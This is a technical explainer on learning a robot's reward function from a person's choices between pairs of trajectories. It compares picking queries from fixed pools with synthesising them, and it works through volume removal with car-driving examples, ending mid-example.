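# Active query synthesis for learning reward functions from trajectory comparisons

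## Learning a reward function from comparisons between trajectories

Active query synthesis is a method for learning how a person wants a robot to behave. A program constructs two possible motions of the robot, rather than picking them from a list as other active methods do, and the person says which is better. The program uses the answer to update its estimate of what she values and to construct the next pair. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every motion, higher for motions the person likes more. A planner can then search for the motion with the highest number, including in situations the person never saw. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to robot motion in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, and several later methods start from their formulation.

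### Why ask for comparisons

The more familiar way to teach a robot is to show it what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's demonstrations. It needs good demonstrations, which people cannot give for many robots. Sadigh (2017) points out in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* that a person cannot coordinate the seven joints of a robot arm at once. Jain and Wojcik make the same point about robot arms in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, and argue that users can provide preferences more easily than optimal motions.

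Even a skilled driver's demonstrations may not show how she wants to be driven. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites driving research which suggests that people prefer an autonomous car to be more timid than their own demonstrations. It also cites work in which people acted consistently cautiously or consistently recklessly in risky situations, even when those actions were suboptimal. A learner that copies such data faithfully ends up with the wrong reward, and more data of the same kind will not fix it. Sadigh adds that the situations that best separate one preference from another are often unusual ones, such as near-collisions, which nobody can stage on a real road for a demonstration. A simulator can show two versions of a near-collision in a few seconds.

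The usual reason for not asking people for a score, such as a manoeuvre's safety from 1 to 10, is that they cannot score robot behaviour reliably. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) state this as a premise in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* but do not measure it. It is plausible, since one person's 7 may be another's 5 and the same person's 7 may drift over an afternoon, but the case against scores has less support than the case against demonstrations.

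A choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit of information, while a demonstration gives an action for every time step. Twenty answers can therefore separate at most 2^20 candidate reward functions, about a million, and only if the person makes no mistakes and every question splits the remaining candidates evenly. Most questions yield far less than one bit, so the choice of which pair to show matters a lot.

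### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is a finite sequence of states and actions that obeys the system's dynamics. For a car, the states might be its position, heading and speed at each time step, and the actions its steering and acceleration. When the dynamics are deterministic, the starting state and the actions determine the whole trajectory, so changing a trajectory means changing those numbers. A comparison query consists of two trajectories, A and B, and the question of which one the person prefers. In the driving experiments, both trajectories start from the same situation and the other cars make the same moves, so that only the behaviour being compared differs.

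No one could learn a separate value for each of infinitely many trajectories from a few dozen answers. The standard approach therefore reduces a trajectory to a handful of features, numbers that summarise it, which form a vector φ. Sadigh used five in her driving simulation: closeness to the road's edges, lane keeping, speed, heading relative to the road, and closeness to the other car, each summed over the time steps. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

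R(A) = w·φ(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + … + w_dφ_d(A)

The only unknowns are the reward weights w, which represent how much the person values each feature. The reward of A minus the reward of B is w·ψ, where ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) is the feature difference. Under this model, two pairs of trajectories with the same ψ are the same question, even if they look different on screen.

A small example makes this concrete. A car has two features, its average speed in metres per second and its smallest distance from another car in metres. The person likes more of both, and her weights are (cos t, sin t) for some unknown angle t between 0 and 90 degrees. At t = 0 only speed counts for her, at 90 degrees only distance. In between, tan t is the speed she would give up for one more metre of room. Let trajectory A be faster than B by a and closer to the other car by b. Then ψ = (a, −b), and

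w·ψ = a cos t − b sin t,

which is positive exactly when tan t is less than a/b. So the person prefers A if and only if tan t < a/b.

### An answer without noise

Suppose every angle is equally likely at the start and the person never errs. The program shows her a pair in which A is 4 m/s faster and 4 m closer, so a/b = 1. If she picks A, then tan t < 1, so t is below 45°, which rules out half of the possible angles. To halve the rest, the next pair must have a/b = tan 22.5° ≈ 0.41, for instance with A 1.7 m/s faster and 4 m closer.

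If the first pair were instead chosen carelessly, with A only 0.6 m/s faster and still 4 m closer, the threshold would be about 9 degrees. The person would pick B nine times out of ten, and that answer would rule out only a tenth of the range.

The same geometry holds with more features. The weights for which the person would be indifferent satisfy w·ψ = 0, so they form a plane (a hyperplane beyond three dimensions) perpendicular to ψ. A noise-free answer rules out the weights on one side of this plane. The plane always passes through the origin, because w = 0 satisfies the equation for any ψ, so the choice of pair can change only the plane's orientation.

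For the same reason, only the direction of w matters here. If w·ψ is positive, so is (cw)·ψ for any positive c, which means someone who cares twice as much about everything makes the same choices. Noiseless answers therefore can't reveal the length of w, and Bıyık and Sadigh restrict it to at most 1. The example fixes the length at exactly 1, which leaves one unknown, t.

Entropy puts a number on how much uncertainty remains. For a list of possibilities with probabilities pᵢ it is

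H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

in bits. Four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and certainty has 0. For a continuous quantity such as t an integral replaces the sum. Its absolute value then depends on the units of t, but a drop in entropy does not, and halving an evenly spread range always removes one bit. The opening question with its threshold at 45 degrees therefore yields the full bit. The one at 9 degrees yields 0.47 bits on average: a big drop on the rare occasions when the person picks A, and very little otherwise.

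### An answer with noise

People make mistakes, mostly when the options are close. Bıyık and colleagues describe a car that must learn how fast its owner wants to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would split the range in half, but no human could answer it.

A response model gives the probability of each answer, given the weights and the pair. The common choice supposes that the person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two options, everything except the difference in reward cancels, and what remains is the logistic function:

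P(person picks A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ))

When two trajectories have equal reward, the person is equally likely to choose either. She chooses the better one 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) multiplies the reward by a rationality coefficient β, which sets how reliable the person is overall. At β = 0 she answers at random, and as β grows she approaches the errorless person of the previous section. The numbers below use β = 1.

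The belief is the current probability distribution over the weights. After each answer, Bayes' rule updates it:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer | w) × old belief in w

The answer now scales each candidate's probability up or down according to how well that candidate predicted the answer, without eliminating any candidates. We can illustrate this by reducing the example to four candidate angles, each with probability 0.25, and using the pair in which A is 4 m/s faster and 4 m closer. The person picks A.

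| Angle t | Reward difference w·ψ | Probability of picking A | Belief before | Belief after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 2.83 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 35° | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 55° | −0.98 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 75° | −2.83 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Entropy falls by 0.42 bits, from 2 to 1.58. Without noise, the same answer would have left 15° and 35° with probability one half each, a drop of a full bit. If A were only 1 m/s faster and 1 m closer, the threshold would still be 45° and an errorless person's answer would be just as informative, but under the logistic model entropy would drop by only 0.05 bits. So the size of ψ matters as well as its direction, and the trajectories in a good pair have to differ visibly in their features.

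Under the logistic model, the length of w matters as well as its direction. The weights w and 2w rank all trajectories identically but predict different error rates. At 15 degrees with the small pair, doubling the weights raises the probability of picking A from 67% to 80%. Sadigh starts from a uniform belief over the unit ball (all weight vectors of length at most 1), so in her set-up the length of w is partly an estimate of how consistent the person is.

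With five features, a table over all candidates is no longer practical, so Sadigh represents the belief by samples. She draws them with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits weight vectors in proportion to their probability. The logistic function is log-concave in w (its logarithm curves downwards everywhere), and products of log-concave functions are log-concave too. So however many answers come in, the belief never splits into separate peaks where the walk could get stuck.

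### Measuring how close the estimate is

In simulation the experimenter knows the true weights, because she chose them and programmed the simulated person to answer accordingly. The usual yardstick is then the alignment score, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true weights:

alignment = (w_true · ŵ) / (‖w_true‖ ‖ŵ‖)

The cosine between the true and estimated weight vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Bıyık and Sadigh take the cosine for the average weight vector under the belief, while Sadigh averages the cosine over the whole belief, which also gives a lower score when the belief is still spread out. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Suppose the true angle in the car example is 30 degrees. Before any question, the average weight vector points at 45 degrees, and Bıyık and Sadigh's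 version already gives 0.97, against 0.87 for Sadigh's. After the noise-free answer that leaves 0 to 45 degrees, the scores are 0.99 and 0.97.

The cosine also changes slowly near its maximum, so an alignment of 0.9 corresponds to an error of 26 degrees, and 0.99 to an error of 8. How much such an error matters depends on the task, since two somewhat different weight vectors may lead a planner to nearly the same motion. With real users there is no true w to compare against, so experimenters must use other evidence, such as how people rate the resulting behaviour.

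### What the linear model takes for granted

Bıyık and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, assume that the features are given. If the person cares about something that is not among them, the update will adjust the weights of the given features instead. Suppose the faster trajectory in the car example also brakes harshly, and she rejects it for that. The program has no feature for braking, so it raises its estimate of how much she values distance. Sadigh warns that when a feature is missing, or when the true reward is not a weighted sum, learning may never converge to the true reward function. Bıyık gives an example of the second problem, a mini-golf task in which users gave different scores to eight targets. The best shot under a linear reward always lands near a corner of the area the robot can reach, so no choice of weights can represent a preference for a target in the middle.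 *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) avoids this restriction by modeling the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions.

The model also assumes that a person has one stable preference. Suppose a driver is in a hurry on weekdays (t = 15°) and careful at weekends, when she has children in the car (t = 75°). She sees the 4 m/s, 4 m pair twice, and picks A on Friday and B on Saturday. Multiplying the two likelihoods puts 79% of the belief on 35° and 55°, which lie between her two preferences and match neither. Pooling answers from several people can cause the same error. Bıyık treats both cases with richer models, using a mixture of several reward functions and a reward that depends on what has happened so far.

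The logistic noise model assumes that errors depend only on the reward difference, and the update treats answers as independent given w, so the method cannot account for fatigue or a habit of choosing whichever clip came first. Overestimating the person's reliability is more dangerous than underestimating it. If her true angle is 35 degrees, she will pick B in the 4 m/s, 4 m pair 27% of the time. When she does, a program that assumes perfect answers permanently rules out every angle below 45 degrees, including the true one. After the same answer, the logistic update still gives 35 degrees a probability of 0.14, and further questions can correct the error.

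## Why picking from a fixed list does not carry over to robot motion

The belief and the response model determine how useful an answer is, but the program still needs a source of pairs to ask about. Most active learning programs outside robotics pick their questions from a list. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the usual set-up, called pool-based selection. A program starts with a few labelled items and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It scores the items in the pool by how informative their labels would be, asks a person to label the top one, updates its model and repeats the process. The pool is usually closed, meaning that nothing new enters it while the program learns. When the questions are comparisons, the program scores pairs of items instead of single ones.

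This can save a lot of labelling. In one of Settles's examples, a program sorted a collection of 2,000 newsgroup messages into baseball and hockey. It reached 81% accuracy after 30 labels on the messages it was least certain about, compared with 73% when the 30 messages were chosen at random.

In query synthesis, the program can ask about any item that could exist, including one it has just made up, instead of picking from a fixed list. Settles traces the idea to membership queries, which Angluin defined in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). A learner tries to identify an unknown set within some universe of elements. It submits an element of its choice and gets a one-bit reply, yes or no, on whether the element belongs to the set.

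Angluin's first example is a comparison. The universe is all ordered pairs of poker hands that share no card, and the unknown set is the pairs in which the first hand beats the second. A learner might ask whether a hand with two twos beats a hand with two jacks, and the answer would be no. A comparison query has the same form, with trajectories in place of hands, but people sometimes answer incorrectly, while answers based on the rules of poker are always correct.

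A learner that can ask any question may still have no good ones to ask. Angluin considers an unknown set that contains exactly one binary string of length n. In the worst case, each membership query rules out only one string, so the learner needs 2^n − 1 queries. For n = 20 that is 1,048,575 queries, compared with 20 if each query halved the candidates. Reward weights are much easier to learn, because every comparison cuts the whole space of weights with a plane, and the program can often orient that plane to pass near the middle of the belief.

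Angluin also noted a practical difficulty with synthesis, which is that a program learning to recognise tumours may identify which features to ask about but be unable to produce a simulated X-ray that has them. Baum and Lang later found that people could not recognise many of the handwritten characters their program synthesised, so researchers proposed drawing queries from streams or pools of natural examples. Synthesis worked better when nobody had to look at the query. For example, Settles describes a laboratory robot that designed and ran its own growth experiments on yeast, at a hundredth of the cost of random experiments and a third of the cost of always running the cheapest one.

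### What a film catalogue provides

Imagine a film service with 10,000 titles that learns a user's taste by asking which of two films she prefers. Picking the pairs from the catalogue is the obvious approach, and it rests on four premises:

1. The items already exist.
2. The program can score every candidate question.
3. The list contains informative pairs.
4. The setting of the choice is fixed, so that a question consists of two items and nothing else.

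The first is trivially true of films, and the others are at least plausible. None of them is obvious for trajectories.

### Somebody has to make the trajectories

There is no list of every motion a robot could make. The logs of a fleet of cars come closest, but they record ordinary driving and contain few of the near-collisions that would be informative to ask about.

Researchers who want a fixed list of trajectories therefore build one. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated a seven-joint arm that carries a utensil in one scene and a cup of coffee in another. For each scene they drew 5,000 random pairs of start and goal poses, joined each pair by a straight line in the space of joint angles, and bent every line in 10 random smooth ways. This produced a bank of 50,000 trajectories per scene, each with 21 waypoints. The contents of such a bank depend on how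 it was generated, so this one probably lacks motions that random smooth bending doesn't produce, such as a pause halfway along.

Still, new trajectories are easier to make than new films, because any sequence of actions run through a simulator yields a trajectory that obeys the dynamics. Starting from the desired features and finding actions that produce them is harder, much as with Angluin's X-rays. For example, a program may have to search for actions that make a trajectory 4 m/s faster and 4 m closer to the other car, and there may be none.

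### The number of pairs

The film catalogue contains 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 pairs, or about 5 × 10^7. A computer that scored a million pairs per second would score them all in 50 seconds.

Suppose the program holds a car's steering and acceleration constant over each of five intervals, so that ten numbers describe a trajectory. If each number can take ten levels, there are 10^10 trajectories and about 5 × 10^19 pairs, and the same computer would need 1.6 million years to go through them. Ten levels is also coarse, and a hundred would give 10^20 trajectories. An arm with seven joints would have 10^35 trajectories even with ten levels.

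These figures overstate the problem, because a great many pairs have nearly the same feature difference ψ and so amount to nearly the same question. With five features, a noise-free answer depends only on the orientation of a plane in five dimensions, which takes four angles to describe. A grid with 32 values for each angle has about a million orientations, and 1,450 trajectories are enough to form a million pairs. But the program can learn a trajectory's features only by simulating it, so nobody knows in advance which 1,450 trajectories would spread their feature differences evenly over that grid, or whether the dynamics allow it.

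Query synthesis searches the same space without listing every pair. It starts from some pair of action sequences, works out how the score would change if each number changed slightly, and adjusts all the numbers together to raise the score. The computation per step depends on the twenty numbers that describe a pair, not on the number of pairs. However, the search may stop at a pair that scores higher than its neighbours but is not the best overall.

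### Whether the list contains a good question

In the car example, the person picks the faster trajectory A if her angle t is below the pair's threshold, and B otherwise. Suppose she never errs, t is 50 degrees, and the pool contains three pairs, with thresholds at 10, 20 and 80 degrees.

The program asks about the 20-degree pair first, since it comes closest to splitting the range in half. She picks B, so t is above 20. The 10-degree pair is now useless, because anyone with t above 20 would pick B. Her answer to the 80-degree pair rules out values above 80. No other pair in the pool can narrow the range further, so t could still be anywhere between 20 and 80 degrees, an interval of 60 degrees.

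A program that constructs its pairs can put each threshold in the middle of whatever range remains:

| Question | A is 4 m closer and faster by | Threshold | Her choice | Angles left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0 m/s | 45° | B | 45° to 90° |
| 2 | 9.7 m/s | 67.5° | A | 45° to 67.5° |
| 3 | 6.0 m/s | 56.3° | A | 45° to 56.3° |
| 4 | 4.9 m/s | 50.6° | A | 45° to 50.6° |
| 5 | 4.4 m/s | 47.8° | B | 47.8° to 50.6° |

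Five answers leave a range of 2.8 degrees. Part of the advantage comes from asking more questions, but three halvings already leave only 11.3 degrees. The pool is also unlucky, since thresholds at 30, 45 and 60 degrees would have left 15 degrees.

A list of m pairs cuts the range into at most m + 1 intervals, so it needs at least 31 pairs, evenly spaced, to guarantee what five constructed questions achieve. Each constructed question depends on the earlier answers, and the list has to include the questions for every possible sequence of answers. Matching ten questions takes 1,023 pairs, of which any one person sees ten. That is manageable with one unknown angle but becomes hard to manage with four.

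Five clean halvings are a best case, because people's answers are noisy. Under the logistic model with β = 1, a person at 50 degrees who sees the fourth pair in the table picks A only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Noise can also make the poor pool more informative, because a person's error rate depends on how far she is from the threshold. If A is 1.5 m/s faster and 4 m closer, which puts the threshold at 20 degrees, she picks A 11% of the time at 50 degrees and 8% of the time at 55. But telling those two rates apart would take more than 500 repetitions of the same question and a response model accurate enough to trust a three-point difference.

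Merker and colleagues use a real robot to study what to do when a person's demonstrations have taught some features badly. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a bystander. Their program sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant, and corrects its belief about their weights before choosing a query. The corrected belief is narrow over the weights of well-taught features, flat over those of poorly taught ones and concentrated near zero for irrelevant ones. The program then picks the pair from the bank with the highest information gain, the expected drop in entropy about the weights. The baseline uses the same rule with the uncorrected belief from the demonstrations.

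In the two simulated scenes, the queries came from training sets of 30,000 trajectories each, which make about 450 million pairs per set. To score the learned weights, Merker and colleagues took the 20 test trajectories the weights ranked highest and scaled their average true reward by the range of rewards in the test set. They tried 20 configurations, each with one or two poorly taught features, and ran each with five random seeds. On average, the corrected belief beat the baseline by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four queries in the utensil scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and where the utensil pointed.

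Twelve people then answered ten questions in each of two tasks under four conditions. Correcting the belief significantly improved the learned reward, as did telling people which feature the robot was uncertain about and asking them to focus on it. Doing both worked best. So a program can learn usefully from ten answers with a fixed bank, provided it starts from a sensible belief. However, the measure can't show what the bank is missing, because it compares the chosen trajectories only with others from the same bank.

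A kitchen experiment with a Franka arm showed the limits of a bank of trajectories. The arm had to carry a knife past a cat and a stove. Merker and colleagues generated the bank and did all the learning in simulation, and after ten questions ran only the top-ranked trajectories on the arm. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat or the stove, the baseline's trajectories took the knife closer to the neglected one. Trajectories chosen using the corrected belief avoided both. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, all the methods performed about equally well, including one that asked random questions.

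Merker and colleagues attribute that last result partly to the trajectories in the bank. These covered a wide range of knife orientations, so many pairs differed in orientation. Fewer trajectories stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so there were also fewer comparisons from which the robot could learn to balance the two hazards.

This is suggestive, but it does not test picking against construction, because none of Merker and colleagues' methods constructed pairs. They also don't report how many of these trajectories the bank held. The bank must have held some useful pairs, because the corrected belief was flat over the weight of the neglected feature, so the program must have learned that weight from the bank. Merker and colleagues also blame the kitchen, where the arm could reach only a small area. An optimiser would have had the same small area, but it could have searched for the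 few trajectories that avoid both hazards, which a random bend finds only by luck.

A list can also lack good questions because it was restricted to safe trajectories. Participants in the study watched simulated clips because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm is unsafe, and a safety filter would limit the arm to acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues cite an argument that reward models calibrated only on acceptable behaviour give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. A list of safe trajectories would have the same gap, since it contains no pair in which one option is clearly bad.

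### The situation is part of the question

The film service can ask the same question on any evening and expect it to mean roughly the same thing. A trajectory, by contrast, happens somewhere, and its features depend on what else is there. Suppose the car is alone on the road. No trajectory is closer to another car than any other, so b = 0 and the reward difference is

w·ψ = a cos t,

which is positive for every t below 90 degrees. An errorless person picks the faster trajectory whatever her angle, and the answer is worth nothing. A million more trajectories on the same empty road would not help.

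One reason Sadigh and colleagues give for choosing queries actively is that the learned reward function depends strongly on the environments and trajectories used in training. A list can include many scenes, but each added scene increases the number of pairs to score. If three numbers describe the other car (its gap, speed and lateral position, say) and each has ten levels, there are a thousand times as many pairs. On a fixed empty road, a program that constructs trajectories learns as little about distance to other cars as one that picks them from a list. The remedy is to choose the scene along with the trajectories, as some later methods do.

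### Large catalogues run into similar trouble

Films are not as easy a case as the four premises suggest. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-Based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, report a running time of more than a day for an exhaustive search over a catalogue of just 1,682 films, which has about 1.4 million pairs. Their score makes each pair expensive. It is the expected value of information, or how much better the best recommendation is likely to be after the answer than before it:

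EVOI = Σ_r P(r) · max_y E[u(y) | r] − max_y E[u(y)]

Here r runs over the possible answers, y over the items in the catalogue, and u(y) is the user's unknown utility for item y. To evaluate one pair, the program must find the best item after each possible answer, so the computation for a single question grows with the catalogue.

Vendrov and colleagues avoid this problem with a form of query synthesis. They represent each film as a vector of ten numbers learned from the film data, and use gradient ascent to find two hypothetical films whose comparison has a high EVOI. Replacing each hypothetical film with its nearest real neighbour can make the question uninformative, because the two real films may differ only in a respect that carries no useful information. Instead, they work out which real film they would recommend after each of the two possible answers, and ask the user to compare those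 two films. Viappiani and Boutilier had already proved that this swap does not lower the EVOI when the user makes no errors, and that the loss of EVOI is bounded when she answers by the logistic model.

With simulated users, the continuous methods' questions were about as good as those of the better list-based methods. In a synthetic catalogue of 5,000 items, the continuous methods needed five questions to cut regret (the gap in utility between the user's best item and the recommended one) from about 10 to 1, and three list-based methods needed seven. On the film data, the best continuous method and the exhaustive search both needed six questions to cut regret by about 90%, and a simple heuristic needed five. The heuristic draws two possible users at random from the belief and asks about each one's favourite film. On a larger collection of books, the continuous methods did worse than the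 other methods until Vendrov and colleagues used this heuristic to choose the starting point for the gradient ascent.

The gain in speed is clearer, though it depends on which methods are compared. A greedy method builds the pair one item at a time, scanning the list for the best addition, which takes far less work than scoring every pair. A list of a million items is not an obstacle in itself. With a million books and 100 sampled users, the greedy method took 0.77 seconds per question, slightly less than the 0.85 seconds of the fastest continuous method. With 500 sampled users, it took 4.26 seconds, compared with 0.94 for the fastest continuous method.

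If the greedy method's running time kept growing in proportion to the length of the list, choosing each question from the car's 10^10 trajectories would take about two hours. Simulating them all beforehand, at a millisecond each on one processor, would take 116 days. That is far too long for a coarse grid and a single scene, though much less than 1.6 million years.

Constructing queries suits robots better than it suits film services. The optimiser changes the robot's actions directly, so it produces real trajectories that don't have to be matched to items in a catalogue. Vendrov and colleagues also point out that users may have to compare films they haven't seen. A person comparing two short trajectories can watch both on the spot.

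### Lists that the robot makes itself

A robot with a simulator can also generate ten thousand trajectories and pick pairs from those. This approach, called a sampled pool, is the most serious objection to constructing queries by optimisation. Settles notes a similar shortcut for very large pools, where the program scores only a subsample. Speed is another reason to want a sampled pool, since Bıyık and Sadigh describe most active methods for learning from preferences as slow. Experiments comparing sampled pools with optimisation are the best way to measure how much is lost, but the four premises already indicate where to expect a loss.

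The robot can meet the first two premises by sampling trajectories, which only takes computing time. The items exist once the robot has simulated them, and a pool of 10,000 trajectories has no more pairs than the film catalogue.

The need for informative pairs is harder to meet. If the robot samples from the ten-level grid by choosing each number at random, full acceleration in all five intervals appears on average once in 100,000 trajectories, and a pool of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Extreme trajectories like this are often useful because they produce the large feature differences that people can judge reliably. A better sampling method, such as holding the acceleration constant in some of the samples, would fill this gap, but the designer has to think of it beforehand. Otherwise, the robot can keep sampling, and any kind of trajectory that its method can produce will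 eventually appear. So for a pool that the robot can refill, the third premise, too, fails because of the amount of sampling required.

Picking from a truly fixed list fails in principle, because once a person who makes no errors has answered every question on the list, more computation cannot narrow the remaining interval.

The assumption of a fixed setting also fails in principle, and neither a larger pool of trajectories nor an optimiser can fix this while the scene stays the same. In a suitable scene, the choice between sampling and constructing pairs depends on whether a few hundred steps of optimisation find a better pair than random sampling does in the same computing time.

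## Volume removal: optimising a pair of trajectories through the dynamics

Sadigh and colleagues construct a pair of trajectories by optimising the robot's controls to maximise the amount of belief that the person's answer will eliminate, whichever answer she gives. They call this amount the volume removed. Five years later, Bıyık still described volume removal as the dominant approach to generating queries actively.

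For every question, the program goes through four steps:

1. It draws a set of weight vectors from the current belief.
2. It searches for a scene and two control sequences that score highly on those weight vectors.
3. It simulates the two trajectories and asks the person which she prefers.
4. It multiplies the belief by the likelihood of her answer and starts again.

### Adjusting controls instead of positions

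Bıyık and Sadigh, who restate the method, divide a query into four parts: the starting state, the other agents' actions, and one control sequence for each of the two trajectories. Both trajectories share the first two parts. Suppose there are two cars, each car's state takes four numbers (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), and each sequence of steering and acceleration takes ten. The program then chooses 38 numbers: 8 for the starting state, 10 for the other car's actions and 20 for the two trajectories.

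It does not choose the later states. It computes them one after another from the dynamics,

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),

where x(t) is the state at time step t, u(t) contains the controls at that step, and f is the simulator's model of how the cars move.

The method optimises the controls and uses the simulator to compute the trajectories, so every pair it tries obeys the dynamics and is physically possible. If it optimised positions directly, it could raise the score by moving the car 50 metres sideways between two time steps, and it would need a constraint at every step to prevent that. With controls, the remaining constraints are mostly limits on single numbers, such as how hard the car can brake.

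The guarantee depends on the simulator's accuracy, and it doesn't exclude trajectories in which a car swerves off the road at full throttle, since these also obey the dynamics. The method also relies on deterministic dynamics. If the wheels slipped at random, the same controls would produce different trajectories, and the program could not predict which features the person would see. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) say in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that their methods extend easily to random dynamics, but only when the program picks from trajectories it has generated beforehand.

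Optimising over the controls also makes the score harder to compute. Changing a control changes the next state and all later ones, which change the features, then ψ, then the score. For example, a trajectory might have five one-second intervals and a feature that averages the speeds at the end of each. Raising the first acceleration by 0.1 m/s² raises all five speeds, and therefore their average, by 0.1 m/s. Raising the last acceleration by the same amount affects only the final speed, so the average rises by 0.02 m/s. The program multiplies sensitivities like these by the sensitivity of the score to ψ to get the gradient, which points in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

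Longer trajectories also add variables to the optimisation. With T time steps, m controls per step and n numbers in the starting state, a pair has 2Tm + n variables, not counting the other agents' actions. For a seven-joint arm and 20 time steps, the controls alone account for 280. In a 2024 paper, Bıyık and colleagues shortened the tasks to keep the search tractable. Bıyık left a simulated Fetch arm out of one comparison because optimising over all its actions was impractical.

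The program doesn't have to adjust all four parts. Bıyık and Sadigh fixed the other agents' actions in their experiments to get more realistic trajectories. In some of his experiments, Bıyık also fixed the starting state, which prevents the program from setting up an informative situation.

### How much belief an answer removes

Before each question, the belief adds up to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood of the answer and then rescales the product so that it adds up to 1 again. Volume removal measures the product before the rescaling. That product adds up to the average likelihood of the answer under the current belief, so the volume the answer removes is

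V(answer) = 1 − E[p(answer | w)].

When the person makes no errors, this is simply the share of the belief that her answer rules out.

The program doesn't know which answer is coming, so it scores a pair by the smaller of the two amounts,

score = min{V(A), V(B)},

and looks for the pair with the highest score. In the noise-free car example, that gives 0.5 for the opening pair with its threshold at 45 degrees, and 0.1 for the careless pair with its threshold near 9 degrees, which is all that answer B would remove. The minimum makes the score robust to the person's choice, as Bıyık and Sadigh put it: at least this much of the belief will go, whatever she says.

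An alternative is to average over the two answers. *APReL* (2021), which presents a software library for learning rewards from preferences, defines volume removal this way, as the expected difference between the old belief and the unscaled new one. Bıyık proves that for pairs the two definitions select the same queries. Let P be the predicted probability that the person picks A. Answer A removes 1 − P and answer B removes P, so the worst case is the smaller of P and 1 − P. The average is

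P(1 − P) + (1 − P)P = 2P(1 − P).

Both are largest at P = 0.5 and shrink as P moves toward 0 or 1. But the proof assumes that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, and they don't under the likelihood the method uses in practice.

### The capped likelihood

To speed up the sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the logistic function with

p(A | w) = min(1, exp(w·ψ)) and p(B | w) = min(1, exp(−w·ψ)).

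Every weight vector that favours the chosen trajectory gets a likelihood of 1. For the others, it falls exponentially with how much more reward they assign to the rejected trajectory than to the chosen one.

| Reward difference w·ψ | Logistic likelihood of A | Capped likelihood of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 |

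The capped value is always the logistic value times 1 + exp(−|w·ψ|), so it is at most twice as large, and the two values nearly agree when one trajectory is clearly better. But the capped values are not really probabilities, since both answers get a likelihood of 1 when w·ψ = 0.

The cap changes what the program learns from an answer. The four candidate angles in the opening example are 15, 35, 55 and 75 degrees. If the person picks A from the pair in which A is 4 m/s faster and 4 m closer, the logistic update gives these angles probabilities of 0.47, 0.36, 0.14 and 0.03. The capped update gives 0.41, 0.41, 0.15 and 0.02. It does not distinguish 15 degrees from 35, because both favour A.

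It also stops consistent answers from counting as evidence for a longer w, though mistakes still count as evidence for a shorter one.

What the program gets in return is a belief with a very simple shape. Write I = +1 if the person picked A and I = −1 if she picked B. After several answers, the logarithm of the belief inside the unit ball is, up to a constant,

log b(w) = Σ min(0, Iᵢ w·ψᵢ),

where the sum runs over the answers so far. Each term is flat on one side of a plane and falls in a straight line on the other, so the sum never curves upwards, and the belief is log-concave. The logistic function already ensures that, though.

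The cap makes a peak easy to find. No term can exceed zero, and every term equals zero at w = 0, so w = 0 is always one of the highest points. So is every weight vector that agrees with all the answers. If the person has made no mistakes, these highest points are exactly the weights that the noise-free method would have kept, and the belief slopes away from them on all sides. A sampler can therefore start at w = 0 without searching, and it can evaluate the belief with little more than multiplication and addition. Both probably contribute to the speed-up.

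### Drawing weights from the belief

The program samples from the belief with the adaptive Metropolis algorithm (Haario et al., 2001) and uses the samples to estimate the averages in the score.

The ordinary Metropolis algorithm starts at some weight vector w and proposes a random step to a nearby w′. If the belief is higher at w′, the algorithm takes the step. Otherwise, it takes the step with probability b(w′)/b(w) and stays at w the rest of the time. For example, if the natural logarithm of the belief drops by 1, it takes the step 37% of the time. The algorithm uses only the ratio of the two beliefs, so the program never has to normalise them.

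Step size is a problem because, after a few answers, the belief may be narrow in one direction and wide in another. Long steps keep landing where the belief is close to zero, and short steps take many moves to cross the wide direction. The adaptive version measures the spread of the points it has visited so far and gives its proposals the same shape, with longer steps in the directions where the belief is wide.

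With M samples w₁ to w_M, the volume that answer A removes is approximately

V(A) ≈ 1 − (1/M) Σ p(A | w_m).

Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000 samples. If they were independent, the standard error of this estimate would be at most 0.016. It is somewhat larger in practice because neighbouring points of a random walk are correlated.

### The score with two weight vectors

With just two samples, we can work out the score by hand. Suppose the person's angle t is either 22.5 or 67.5 degrees, with equal probability, and consider pairs with ψ = s(1, −1), in which A is s m/s faster and s metres closer to the other car. The reward difference is

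w·ψ = s(cos t − sin t),

which is 0.54s at 22.5 degrees and −0.54s at 67.5 degrees. The first weight vector favours A and the second favours B.

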